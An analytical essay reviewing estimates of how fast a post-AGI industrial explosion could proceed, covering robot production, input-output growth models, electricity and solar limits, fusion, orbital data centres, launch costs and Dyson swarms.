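Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start after the intelligence explosion and to run more slowly, at least at first. Physical tasks are more varied than the work of AI research, and there are fewer recordings of them to train on. The underlying technology also improves more slowly. The computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles at least once a year, but Davidson and Hadshar guess that the doubling time for robots is between one and four years. A company can run millions of copies of an AI model almost immediately after training it, whereas building millions of robots would take years.

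Robot production still has far to go. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates world production.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
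| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Humanoid robot production has grown fast from almost nothing, but most buyers want the robots for research or marketing because the machines can't yet do much useful work. Denain and Rivière consider the trend for four-legged robots more reliable, since companies use them for inspection and security. Robotic arms have been common in factories for decades, and their slow growth shows that a useful robot doesn't automatically lead to explosive growth.

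Robot prices are falling quickly. Chinese firms sell basic four-legged robots for about $1,600, more than 90% less than Boston Dynamics charges. According to Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, China's Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one. He adds that the best systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, and that most of what robots still can't do is due to poor control. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so machines with a competent operator can already do skilled physical work.

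Even if good control software arrived tomorrow, factories would need time to increase production. Denain and Rivière studied sudden rises in demand, such as those for American fighter planes in the Second World War and for drones in Ukraine. In the most comparable cases, the factor by which output grew each year rose to 1.4 to 2.2 times its previous value. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Most parts are plentiful, but each humanoid needs 20 to 40 precision gearboxes for its joints, and the world makes enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

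If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. That range excludes any help from the robots themselves. If production then started at 10 million a year and doubled annually, it would take nearly seven more years to make a billion.

### How fast a whole economy could copy itself

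Robots are only a small part of what a self-copying economy would have to make. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore uses American government tables of what 398 industries buy from each other and how much equipment each one needs. From these, Binder calculates the fastest rate, g, at which every industry could expand together:

x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

Here x lists each industry's output. A gives the materials used up per unit of output, D the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B the stock of equipment required. If a single industry uses half its output as materials and a tenth as replacements, and needs equipment worth half a year's output, then g is (1 − 0.5 − 0.1)/0.5, or 0.8 a year, so output doubles in about ten months. The real tables give a similar answer. Each row below keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

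| Assumption added | Doubling time with factories staffed day and night | Doubling time with factories that never stop |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 10 months | 6 months |
| The economy has to make robots and computers to replace workers | 11 months | 7 months |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice as much capital | 12 months | 7 months |
| Construction and delivery take time | 14 months | 9 months |
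| People consume part of the output | 26 months | 15 months |

This is better evidence than Davidson and Hadshar's two short calculations, but it isn't independent of them. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with helping to suggest their first method, and he thanks Davidson for comments. Wassily Leontief, who invented Binder's method, used it in 1945 to project American steel requirements in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. However, Binder's fastest-growing economy devotes 17% of its output to machinery, compared with 1% today, a much larger change than Leontief had to predict. That shift would take time, and Binder expects several years to pass before total output first doubles.

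He also understates how much the cost of automation matters. In the August article he writes that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computers would not significantly affect growth. But in his own tables, that rise lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 18 when factories are staffed day and night.

All of these figures depend on the assumption that AI and robots can do every job in production. A reader who reposted an interview with Binder (Moorhouse 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*) commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

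### Missing parts, mines and building times

Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers could move to it from the other 19, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. As with research, though, people can't easily change jobs. Missing products may be a bigger problem than missing workers. A robot economy that couldn't make its own advanced chips would grow only as fast as its supply of chips. Binder notes in the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* that each sector's payback time limits the growth of the whole economy, and that energy is the tightest limit with current technology.

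Davidson and Hadshar argue that shortages of raw materials have never capped economic growth, because people have found substitutes, used less or mined more efficiently. They add that the human body is a working machine made mostly of carbon, oxygen and nitrogen, which are abundant. A reader answered that a shortage of good land did hold growth back for most of history. The reader would be surprised by a shortage within the next tenfold expansion, but not within the next thousandfold one. One author replied that societies spend only a small part of their income on materials, and that an economy with more robots could also use more of them in mining.

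On costs, Binder's figures support this reply. He expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines to need two or three times as much capital per unit of output over the first several doublings, which would barely slow growth. Oil is the exception, since a fourfold expansion of the economy would largely exhaust it. But the historical record comes from an economy growing at a few percent a year, so it can't settle whether mines could double their output every year.

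Construction time is a more serious obstacle to the later stages. Suppose capital would grow at a rate a if new factories opened at once, but each one actually takes a time T to start producing. The growth rate g then satisfies

g = a·e^(−g·T)

With a at 0.8 a year and T at six months, g is about 0.59, and capital doubles in 14 months. Making factories ten times as productive raises a to 8 but g only to about 2.4, so capital doubles in three and a half months, compared with one month if there were no delay. Davidson and Hadshar's assumption that halving costs doubles the growth rate fails once doublings take about as long as construction. To double every week with a six-month delay, a factory would have to produce more than two billion times its own value each year. Doubling in days or weeks is possible only if machines can start work within days or weeks, so very small machines would be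 essential.

Permits could add years to these delays, and Binder's more detailed estimates assume that AI removes all of that time. In the interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the researcher Carl Shulman expects some governments to compete for the investment. If the United States restricted building, he says, a country such as the United Arab Emirates could allow it and become enormously rich. That is a good reason to doubt that one country's rules would stop an industrial explosion. But a small country would at first depend on imported chips and machine tools, and exporters could refuse to sell them.

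There would probably be enough demand for the first few doublings of physical output. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's output, or a little over three doublings. After ten doublings, output would be about a thousand times what it is now. He expects competition between companies and between countries to keep reinvestment high, which means much of that output might be more factories or weapons.

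## How fast energy supply could grow

Robots, mines and chip factories all run on energy, and with current technology energy is the tightest limit on Binder's automated economy. Electricity already limits how fast companies can add computers for AI. AI might help people produce more electricity, so how fast supply could grow depends partly on whether that help would arrive before the shortage slowed AI down.

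### Electricity for AI in 2026

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. That was about 1.5% of the roughly 32,400 TWh the world generated that year. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives a central projection of 950 TWh for 2030, almost the same as the 945 TWh in its *Energy demand from AI* a year earlier. In the meantime, the largest technology companies had raised their investment to more than $400 billion a year and planned to spend 75% more in 2026. The projection hardly changed because the IEA also expects longer waits for equipment and grid connections.

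Construction has still been fast. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the agency's annual outlook, published in November, raised the 2030 projection to 1,000 TWh. The agency tracks 93 sites built for AI, and their capacity grew tenfold in two years to 17 gigawatts (GW), about the output of 17 large nuclear reactors.

Electricity use is a poor measure of how much work AI does. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. But requests that involve reasoning, video or agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. A company that couldn't get more power could still get more research out of the power it had.

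The world has enough electricity for data centres overall, but some places can't supply it soon enough. Solar output alone should grow by more than 600 TWh a year until 2030, according to IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*, while the projection of 950 TWh implies that data centres will add only about 93 TWh a year. A company can have a data centre running in two or three years, but IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) shows delays of up to about six years for items such as gas turbines, transformers and transmission lines. It also lists memory chips and chip packaging, so more electricity alone wouldn't remove the limit.

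More than 2,500 GW of power plants, batteries and large users are waiting for grid connections worldwide. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* estimates that better use of existing lines and more flexible rules could let up to 1,600 GW of this connect fairly soon. But the queues overstate demand for connections, because developers often apply in several places or for projects they may never build.

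Texas shows how large the exaggeration can be. By August 2026 the state's queue held more than 474 GW of potential demand, about five times the highest demand its grid has ever met. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres seeking a connection (Cobler 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The grid operator, ERCOT, then stopped letting data centres of 75 MW or more switch on. In September it put 66 GW of projects in its top tier and dropped 302 GW from its first group study.

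Abbott also paused environmental permits for data centres on 21 September, and the state resumed them in mid-November. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that the pause on grid connections had ended. By then, Abbott had lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa. She had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws, according to HPPR's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). Local opposition can therefore stop construction even where land, fuel and money are available, though developers may be able to build elsewhere.

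Some data centre developers are trying to avoid the grid by burning natural gas on site. The IEA calculates that they would have to build 30 to 70% more generating capacity than they use, because data centres need very reliable power and their demand swings sharply. Turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025, so developers who avoid the wait for a grid connection may have to wait for turbines instead. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 GW by 2030.

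Extending the recent trend gives a much larger figure. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) projects that AI will use as much electricity as everything else combined by about 2050. It counts all data-centre demand as AI and assumes this demand grows by 15% a year. If other demand keeps growing at close to 3% a year, AI would reach that level nearer to 2060 on the paper's own starting figures. Growth of 15% is in line with the IEA's projection for the next five years, but there is little reason to expect it to continue for 35. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company with a commercial interest in the idea that industry will outgrow the Earth.

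### How long past transitions took

The best-known evidence on the pace of energy transitions comes from Vaclav Smil, a Czech-Canadian scientist. He measures how long a fuel takes to grow from 5% of the world's energy supply to half.

| Fuel | Reached 5% | Reached 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | About 1840 | About 1900 |
| Oil | About 1915 | Never; peaked at a little over 40% in the 1970s |
| Natural gas | About 1930 | Never; about a quarter today |

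Smil concludes that replacing one main energy source with another takes generations, because people have to replace the mines, pipelines, engines and furnaces as well as the fuel. Benjamin Sovacool, an energy researcher, objected in 2016 that individual countries have moved much faster. After the Dutch discovered a huge gas field at Groningen in 1959, gas rose from about 5% of the country's energy in 1965 to about half in 1971. France raised nuclear power from less than a tenth of its electricity to nearly 40% in about a decade. Arnulf Grubler and colleagues replied that Sovacool was comparing unlike things, since a small country that adopts a proven technology can skip the slow early years. Their reply works well for a new technology such as fusion, but less well for solar power, which is already cheap and proven.

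Smil's measure is also stricter than AI requires, because data centres need extra energy whether or not it replaces coal. A fuel's output can grow quickly without its share rising, as long as other fuels grow too, and the world now burns roughly eight times as much coal as it did in 1900. World oil production grew by about 7% a year from 1880 to 1970, doubling every ten years. That is a better precedent for rapid growth than the table suggests, but still far slower than the yearly doublings that Davidson and Hadshar imagine for robots.

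Solar power's share of the world's energy is still below Smil's starting point. Solar produced 2,723 TWh in 2025, or 8.4% of the world's electricity, according to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026). Electricity made up 23% of the energy people and businesses used, so solar supplied about 2% of the total. If governments carry out their announced policies, the same calculation gives about 6% in 2035. These shares understate solar's contribution somewhat, because an electric motor does more work per unit of energy than a petrol engine.

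### Why solar outran the forecasts

In 2009 the IEA's main scenario had world solar capacity reaching 244 GW in 2030. Actual capacity passed that figure in 2016. For years afterwards the agency's scenarios had roughly the same amount of new solar each year, while actual installations kept rising. The IEA says these scenarios show where existing or announced policies would lead and are not predictions, but many readers used them as predictions.

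Solar grew faster than the scenarios projected for several reasons. German subsidies created a large early market, and Chinese firms then built enormous factories to supply it. Panels are small and identical, so manufacturers get millions of chances to improve the product, whereas the builders of a nuclear plant may wait a decade for their next attempt. Each doubling of cumulative production has cut the price of panels by 20% or more, and lower prices opened up markets that needed no subsidy. A household can also install panels without waiting for a transmission line.

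Official statistics can miss growth of this kind. Mail & Guardian's *Global energy crisis sharpens Africa's push for electricity access* (2026) reports that Africa imported about 26 GW of solar equipment in 2025 but recorded only about 10 GW of installations. Some of the unrecorded equipment may be in warehouses or have gone to other countries, but satellite images showed over 50% more large solar farms than the records did.

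The latest projection may repeat the old mistake, because it again shows yearly additions to solar output almost levelling off. Solar output grew about tenfold in the decade to 2025, but the Hindustan Times figures show it growing only 3.4-fold in the next, to 9,381 TWh. That is an average increase of about 670 TWh a year, hardly more than the roughly 600 TWh expected each year until 2030. A slowdown is more plausible this time, because sunny regions such as California already have so much solar power at midday that another panel earns little unless its output can be stored. Further growth there depends on batteries and power lines as well as panels.

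### The limit set by energy payback

Making a solar panel takes energy. The energy payback time, T, is how long the panel must run to produce as much energy as went into making and installing it. If a share f of all solar output goes into making new panels, then each year the existing panels supply enough energy to add f/T times their own number. Capacity, C, therefore grows at

dC/dt = (f/T)·C

and doubles in T·ln 2/f years. Fraunhofer ISE, a German solar research institute, puts the payback time of rooftop systems at a little under half a year in India and about 1.4 years in Canada, with much of Europe near one year.

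| Payback time | Growth and doubling time if f = 0.1 | Growth and doubling time if f = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 20% a year, 3.5 years | 200% a year, 4 months |
| 1 year | 10% a year, 7 years | 100% a year, 8 months |
| 18 months | 7% a year, 10 years | 67% a year, 12 months |

With f at 1, no solar power would be left for other purposes, so the right-hand column is an extreme case. Even the 10% in the middle row is about three times the 3% growth in world electricity demand that IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) gives for 2025. Replacing old panels would make little difference, because panels last about 30 years and few in a fleet growing this fast would be that old.

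The limit applies only if solar panels have to supply all the energy for making more panels. At present they don't; the Chinese factories that make them run largely on coal power. With a payback time of one year, adding 600 TWh of yearly solar output takes about 600 TWh of energy, which is less than 2% of the electricity the world already generates. So energy payback doesn't limit solar growth today, but it would matter much more once solar supplied most of the world's energy.

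Money is a tighter limit. Suppose a solar farm costs $700 for each kilowatt of capacity and sells 1,500 kilowatt-hours a year at 4.5 cents each. It earns about $68 a year and takes over ten years to pay for itself, even though it repays the energy used to build it in one. Paying for itself takes longer because the farm's cost also includes labour, land, steel, factories and profit. This is why energy can be the slowest part of Binder's automated economy even when energy payback times are short. Cheap robot labour would reduce some of these costs, but not all of them.

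Construction delays also slow growth. By the formula for building delays in the previous section, a one-year wait between making a panel and switching it on would cut the fastest growth rate (T and f both at 1) from 100% a year to about 57%. Capacity would then double in 15 months instead of eight. A wait of several years for a grid connection would slow growth far more.

Energy supply could grow a good deal before materials or land run short. Solar manufacturers already buy about a sixth of the world's silver, so fewer than three more doublings of panel production would use all of it if each panel kept using as much silver as today. Some firms are replacing silver with copper, which is much more abundant. To match all the electricity the world generated in 2025, solar farms averaging 10 watts per square metre over the year, including the gaps between panels, would have to cover about 370,000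 square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Germany. Eight or nine doublings of that area would cover all the land on Earth, so there is not enough land for the thousandfold expansion that some writers on the industrial explosion describe.

Storage has to grow alongside solar panels, because data centres and factories also run at night. The IEA expects grid batteries to rise from 297 GW in 2025 to 2,148 GW in 2035. Batteries that store enough power for one night would not be enough for a cloudy winter, so places far from the equator would also need long transmission lines, other power sources or fuel made with summer electricity.

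### What AI has done for energy so far

AI could help soonest with existing equipment. In 2016 DeepMind reported that its software had cut the energy used to cool one of Google's data centres by 40%. Grid operators use similar methods to forecast wind and solar output, spot failing transformers, and work out how much power a line can safely carry in the day's weather. The IEA estimates that known uses of AI could save 3% of the world's final energy use by 2035, but faster economic growth from AI might add 1 to 4% to energy demand, which could cancel out that saving. Energy companies told the agency that their main obstacle to using AI was a lack of digital skills, which better AI might partly solve.

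In materials research, the gap between a prediction and a product is wide. DeepMind announced in 2023 that its GNoME system had found 380,000 crystals likely to be stable. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri looked at a sample and found little evidence of materials that were at once new, credible and useful. In the same year a robotic laboratory at Berkeley reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days, but other researchers re-examined the data and argued that none of them was new. Microsoft and a US government laboratory had a more concrete result. They used AI to narrow 32 million candidates to a battery material that needs about 70% less lithium, then built working test cells. Nobody has yet shown that the material can survive years of charging or that a factory can make it cheaply.

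AI can help engineers simulate nuclear reactors and draft the documents that regulators require, but the main problem in Western countries has been building reactors on time. The two newest at the Vogtle plant in Georgia began operating about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, although engineers had finished the basic design long before. Data-centre companies hope that small factory-built reactors will do better. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that these companies' conditional agreements to buy power from developers of such reactors, if the plants are built, have grown from 25 to 45 GW. By the end of 2023, Russia and China had each put a small reactor of a new type into service, but neither had built a fleet.

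Fusion has the most impressive demonstrations of AI but is the furthest from supplying power. It releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually in a gas heated to over 100 million degrees. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that holds this gas, called a plasma, in place with magnets. In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a control program in simulation, then used it to run all 19 control coils of a real tokamak, where it held the plasma in several difficult shapes. In 2024 a Princeton-led team used AI on a tokamak in San Diego to predict a common instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and steer the plasma away from it.

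Neither tokamak in these experiments produced more energy than it consumed. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California, which fires lasers at a fuel pellet, got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. A power plant would also need walls that survive years of bombardment by neutrons and a way to make its own tritium, a rare fuel, and better plasma control provides neither. In 2025 Google agreed to buy 200 megawatts from a fusion plant that Commonwealth Fusion Systems hopes to open in the early 2030s, though the company had not yet run the smaller machine meant to prove the design.

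A single fusion plant would add almost nothing to world supply, even if it worked perfectly. If the first one opened in 2035, produced 400 megawatts and ran 90% of the time, it would generate about 3.2 TWh a year. Supplying 5% of the electricity the world used in 2025 would take over 500 such plants, or nine doublings. Fusion would reach that level in 2053 if the number of plants doubled every two years, or in 2044 if it doubled every year. Ordinary nuclear power, with strong government support, took about twenty years to go from its first commercial plants in the 1950s to 5% of the world's electricity. AI and robots might shorten that time considerably for fusion, but they would also make solar panels and batteries cheaper, and factories already make those by the million.

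## Industry and settlement in space

An economy that kept doubling would eventually run out of land for solar farms. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, which would then be a good reason to build in space. Most proposed sequences put this step late, because lifting anything into orbit is expensive and people can't easily live there to run the machines. Large-scale industry in space therefore needs capable robots, and those robots would have plenty of room to expand on Earth first.

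Computing could make industry move into space sooner, because a data centre mainly needs electricity and can send its results to Earth by radio. Military rivalry could also speed up the move.

### Cheaper launch

Launching a kilogram into low orbit costs about $1,500 today, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026). For that cost to fall far enough, both stages of a large rocket must be reused many times. The leading candidate is SpaceX's Starship, which has a booster and an upper stage called the Ship. Forethought assumes that a booster costs $60 million, a Ship costs $30 million, and operations initially cost $5 million per flight. If each stage flies ten times, a flight costs $14 million ($6 million for the booster, $3 million for the Ship and $5 million for operations). At 150 tonnes per flight, that is about $93 a kilogram.

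| Flights per booster | Flights per Ship | Cost per flight | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $95 million | $475 |
| 10 | 1 | $41 million | $228 |
| 10 | 10 | $14 million | $93 |
| 25 | 25 | $7.6 million | $51 |
| 100 | 100 | $2.9 million | $19 |

Fuel and ground operations set a minimum cost of about $13. Ten flights per booster looks modest, since SpaceX's smaller Falcon boosters typically fly about 15 times and one has flown 33. The Ship is harder to reuse because it comes back from orbital speed and its heat shield has to survive more than 1,400°C. By early 2026 SpaceX had reflown a booster but had never caught a Ship. Starship has since made its first flight to orbit, according to Formosa Deportiva's *SpaceX launches Google AI chips into orbit*. A reader of Forethought's newsletter estimated a less than 5% chance of launch costs reaching $100 a kilogram, or of Starship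 flying daily, by 2032.

These figures are also costs, and a company with no competitors can charge much more. Launches are already scarce. In Payload's *State of the Space Industry 2026*, one satellite company says it constantly struggles to get onto SpaceX flights. Saxena (2026) reports in *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute* that a Vulcan rocket failed in November and destroyed 40 Amazon satellites. SpaceX's own data centres might therefore get cheap launches years before anyone else's.

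### Computing in orbit

Starcloud, an American start-up, launched an Nvidia H100 processor in November 2025 and trained a small AI model on it in orbit. A Chinese project has 12 computing satellites in orbit and has run Alibaba's Qwen3 model there. On 1 October 2026 Google launched a refrigerator-sized satellite with four of its own chips, which together have about the computing power of one server. The chips can run for about 15 minutes before they must shut down to cool, according to Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?*. Google has since booked a launch for more satellites on Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket (Jewett 2026, *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*).

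SpaceX's plans are much larger. In January it applied to operate up to a million data-centre satellites, about 59 times the number of satellites of every kind then in orbit. The US government approved the application on 25 November (Digital Journal, *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites*, 2026). Six days later Nvidia announced a version of its Vera Rubin computing platform that it had redesigned for space with SpaceX (Jewett, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*, 2026). The platform will go into SpaceX's Starmind satellites (Wall, *The heart of Starmind*, 2026), which SpaceX says it will start deploying in 2027.

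The main attraction of space for industry is sunlight. A satellite that follows the line between day and night can stay in the sun about 95% of the time. Forethought estimates that a solar panel there produces three to five times as much energy as one at a good site on Earth, and it needs hardly any batteries.

Heat is the best-known objection, because there is no air or water in orbit to carry it away. A satellite has to radiate its heat, and the heat a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. A white panel at 20°C that radiates from both sides gives off about 770 watts per square metre and absorbs about 137 from the Sun and the Earth, so it removes a net 633. At 40°C it removes 866. A megawatt of chips would need about 1,150 to 1,600 square metres of radiator. Saxena cites 13,000 square feet, or about 1,200 square metres, which is within that range. The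 solar panels for the same satellite would cover about 8,000 square metres.

The weight of the radiators is less certain. Those on the International Space Station remove about 13 watts of heat per kilogram, while Forethought assumes 175 to 360 from carbon-fibre panels that nobody has flown at this scale. At a launch price of $250 a kilogram, launching radiators for a gigawatt would cost about $19 billion at 13 watts per kilogram and $1.4 billion at 175. Google's satellite is a small test craft with little room for radiators, so it doesn't resolve this uncertainty.

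Radiation looks manageable for chips in low orbits. At 550 km, behind a centimetre of aluminium, a chip would absorb about 750 rad in five years. Google tested one of its chips in a particle beam and saw the first memory irregularities at 2,000 rad, but no permanent faults up to 15,000 rad. At 800 km the dose is roughly ten times higher, which could become a problem if crowding forces operators into higher orbits.

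The lack of repairs may matter more. In a cluster of 16,384 processors on Earth, Meta had 419 hardware failures in 54 days, but technicians could replace the broken parts. Forethought assumes that an orbital data centre would lose 9% of its computing power a year, or 38% over five years. Meta's rate is equivalent to about 17% a year, so Forethought's figure presumably leaves out faults in parts other than the processors. At 17% a year, the loss over five years would be about 60%.

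Current links between satellites are also far too slow for training the largest AI models, which requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. Answering users' requests in orbit is much easier than training there, because each satellite can handle a request by itself.

### A break-even launch cost

Suppose a power plant on the ground costs G dollars for each kilowatt of continuous supply, and solar panels in orbit that supply the same amount cost H dollars and weigh m kilograms. Power in orbit is cheaper if launch costs less per kilogram than

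L = (G − H)/m

Forethought puts G at $5,590 for solar panels with batteries and gas backup, H at $1,198, and m at 17.56 kg. L is then (5,590 − 1,198)/17.56, or about $250 per kg.

This figure overstates the case for orbit because it charges the entire cost of the ground plant to five years, the working life of a satellite, although the plant would run for much longer. If only half the plant's cost were charged to those five years, L would be (2,795 − 1,198)/17.56, or about $91.

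Forethought's estimates for whole data centres avoid the problem by spreading the cost of ground construction over 20 years. A gigawatt of computing on Earth, with its own solar and gas power, costs $36.8 billion per five-year cycle. In orbit it costs $48.2 billion if launch costs $250 a kilogram, $35.0 billion at $100, and $30.3 billion at $50. Chips account for $25.6 billion in every case, so moving to orbit could save at most about $11 billion.

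The two cheaper orbital cases also assume equipment 17% and 54% lighter than in the first case. With the first case's equipment, launch would have to cost well under $100 per kilogram to match the ground. Forethought calculates that 145 Starship flights, the most that American regulators currently allow in a year, could carry about half a gigawatt of capacity, which implies about 44 kg per kilowatt. Boston Consulting Group (2026) puts the cost of launching a gigawatt at $30 billion at today's prices, which implies only 20 kg per kilowatt. This difference alone makes the break-even launch cost uncertain by a factor of about two until somebody builds one of these satellites at full size.

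Without transformative AI, Forethought doesn't expect orbit to hold a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030. In its slow scenario, 18 Starships make 1,095 flights in 2031 and carry about 4 GW of computing capacity, compared with perhaps 100 GW built on the ground by 2030. In its fast scenario, Starships make more than 10,000 flights a year, and orbit has up to 100 GW by the end of 2030.

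Local opposition to data centres could matter more than launch costs in deciding whether they move to orbit. Voters in ten American states backed restrictions on data centres in November 2026. Even at a launch price of $250 a kilogram, a data centre in orbit would cost only 31% more than one on the ground, and a company that couldn't get permission to build on Earth might pay that.

### Mining and manufacturing off Earth

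Orbital data centres would still come from factories on Earth. Industry in space could grow without a matching increase in launches only if machines there made most of the next machines from local material. If they made 90% of each new machine by weight, every tonne sent from Earth would yield ten tonnes of equipment, and at 99% it would yield a hundred. Computer chips are hard to make but light, so a lunar factory could import them for a long time. The Moon's weaker gravity also helps, since a kilogram needs about 2.8 megajoules to escape it, compared with 63 for Earth's.

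Space missions have so far collected or produced only small amounts of material from asteroids and Mars. Japan's Hayabusa2 probe brought back about 5 grams of one asteroid, and NASA's OSIRIS-REx brought back about 120 grams of another. A device on a NASA rover made about 120 grams of oxygen from the Martian atmosphere. Larger projects on the Moon would need power through the two-week lunar night, and the German Marshall Fund's *Powering the Next Space Age* reports that NASA has set a 2030 target for a nuclear reactor there. China and Russia plan a reactor-powered lunar base for the mid-2030s. Neither project is a self-replicating factory, and nobody has yet built one even on Earth, where repairs are easy.

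### Collectors around the Sun

A Dyson swarm, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, is a vast number of separate solar collectors in orbit around the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, describe how to build one out of the planet Mercury. They wanted to show how easily an alien civilisation could have spread, which makes it more puzzling that we see no sign of any. Their plan has four steps:

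1. Machines build one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
2. A tenth of the energy throws rock into space, at about nine megajoules a kilogram. The rest goes into processing the rock or is lost.
3. Over five years, factories turn half of this rock into thin collectors and put them in orbit around the Sun.
4. The collectors beam energy back to Mercury, which pays for more mining.

Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of it removed in the last four years. Processing the last of the rock takes another five years, so the swarm grows from 1 square kilometre to 42 million billion in about 36 years. That is 55 doublings, or one every eight months on average. Growth can be this fast despite the five-year processing delay because each square metre of collector supplies enough energy in a year to lift the rock for about 135 more. If the finished swarm captured a third of the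 Sun's output, it would supply 34 trillion times the world's average electricity output in 2025.

The result doesn't depend much on mining efficiency. If each unit of energy lifted a tenth as much rock, the doubling time would lengthen only from about 8.5 months to 13.5, by the formula for building delays used earlier for factories. The result depends far more on the assumption that energy is the only scarce input, so that mines, launchers and factories always multiply as fast as the power supply. Armstrong and Sandberg justify this by assuming that people can eventually automate any task, including building the machines.

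Heat is a serious problem in the last few years of the schedule. Lifting all of Mercury takes about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, a tenth of the energy used, so the other nine-tenths is about 1.6 × 10³¹ joules. If only 1% of that turned into heat at the surface during the last four years, each square metre would have to radiate about 17 megawatts. The surface would reach nearly 4,000°C, far above the boiling point of iron. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the difficulty of cooling the core but don't slow the schedule to allow for it.

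*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, favours dismantling asteroids, which would shed heat more easily because they are small and far apart. The main asteroid belt has less than 1% of Mercury's mass, so the collectors would have to be much thinner than ones made from Mercury. The essay estimates that construction would take 20 to 60 years, but describes this as a subjective opinion. The closest thing to such a collector that anyone has flown is probably Japan's IKAROS solar sail of 2010, a film about 14 metres on each side.

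### Probes to other stars

Armstrong and Sandberg then calculate how long a finished swarm would take to supply the energy to launch probes to every galaxy within reach. Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that can land on an asteroid and build copies of itself. The replicator weighs 30 grams, and most of the probe's remaining mass is fuel for slowing down. The launchers are fixed in place and turn half of their energy into motion.

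| Way of slowing down | Launch mass | Speed, as a share of light speed | Probes | Launch energy takes | With a 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 35 tonnes | 50% | 231 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 15 tonnes | 80% | 1.5 billion | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 5 kg | 99% | 165 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 1 kg | 99% | 165 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

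The six hours in the title come from the fusion row. The times are for collecting the energy, and the journeys would take millions or billions of years. After arriving, the replicators would build their own swarms and send probes to the other stars in the galaxy.

The last column shows how much depends on the 30-gram replicator. Armstrong and Sandberg base its size on nature, where an acorn weighing about a gram can grow into an oak tree. The 500-tonne version comes from Robert Freitas's detailed 1980 design, which would have taken 500 years to copy itself. Like the fruit flies in Davidson and Hadshar's estimate, an acorn depends on other living things, so it is weak evidence about what 30 grams could do on a bare asteroid. But their argument about aliens holds even with the larger machine, because 11,400 years is very short compared with the age of a galaxy.

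The fission row is more sensitive to its assumptions. Under the rocket equation, starting mass grows exponentially as engines become less efficient, and Armstrong and Sandberg admit that their assumption of 90% efficiency may be their least conservative. Halving the efficiency would make each probe about 300 times as heavy. Present spacecraft are far slower than any of these speeds. Voyager 1 travels at about 17 km a second, or 0.006% of the speed of light, and would take some 75,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star.

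### Whether the first mover could keep its lead

If industry in space grows by copying itself, whoever starts first could end up with most of it. In a podcast episode that Forethought (2026) released in November, Tom Davidson and Avi Parrack, lead author of Forethought's report on orbital data centres, discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying.

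An American share of 99% of the mass launched is plausible for a while. The 1,095 flights in Forethought's slow scenario would lift about 164,000 tonnes a year, and the American share would be 99% if everyone else together launched about 1,700 tonnes. China's planned Long March 9, with a payload of 150 tonnes, could carry that in a dozen flights, but Forethought doesn't expect it to fly before 2030. The American lead would belong mainly to SpaceX, which makes more than five in six American launches, according to CSET's *Key Takeaways from “Shaping the U.S. Space Launch Market”*.

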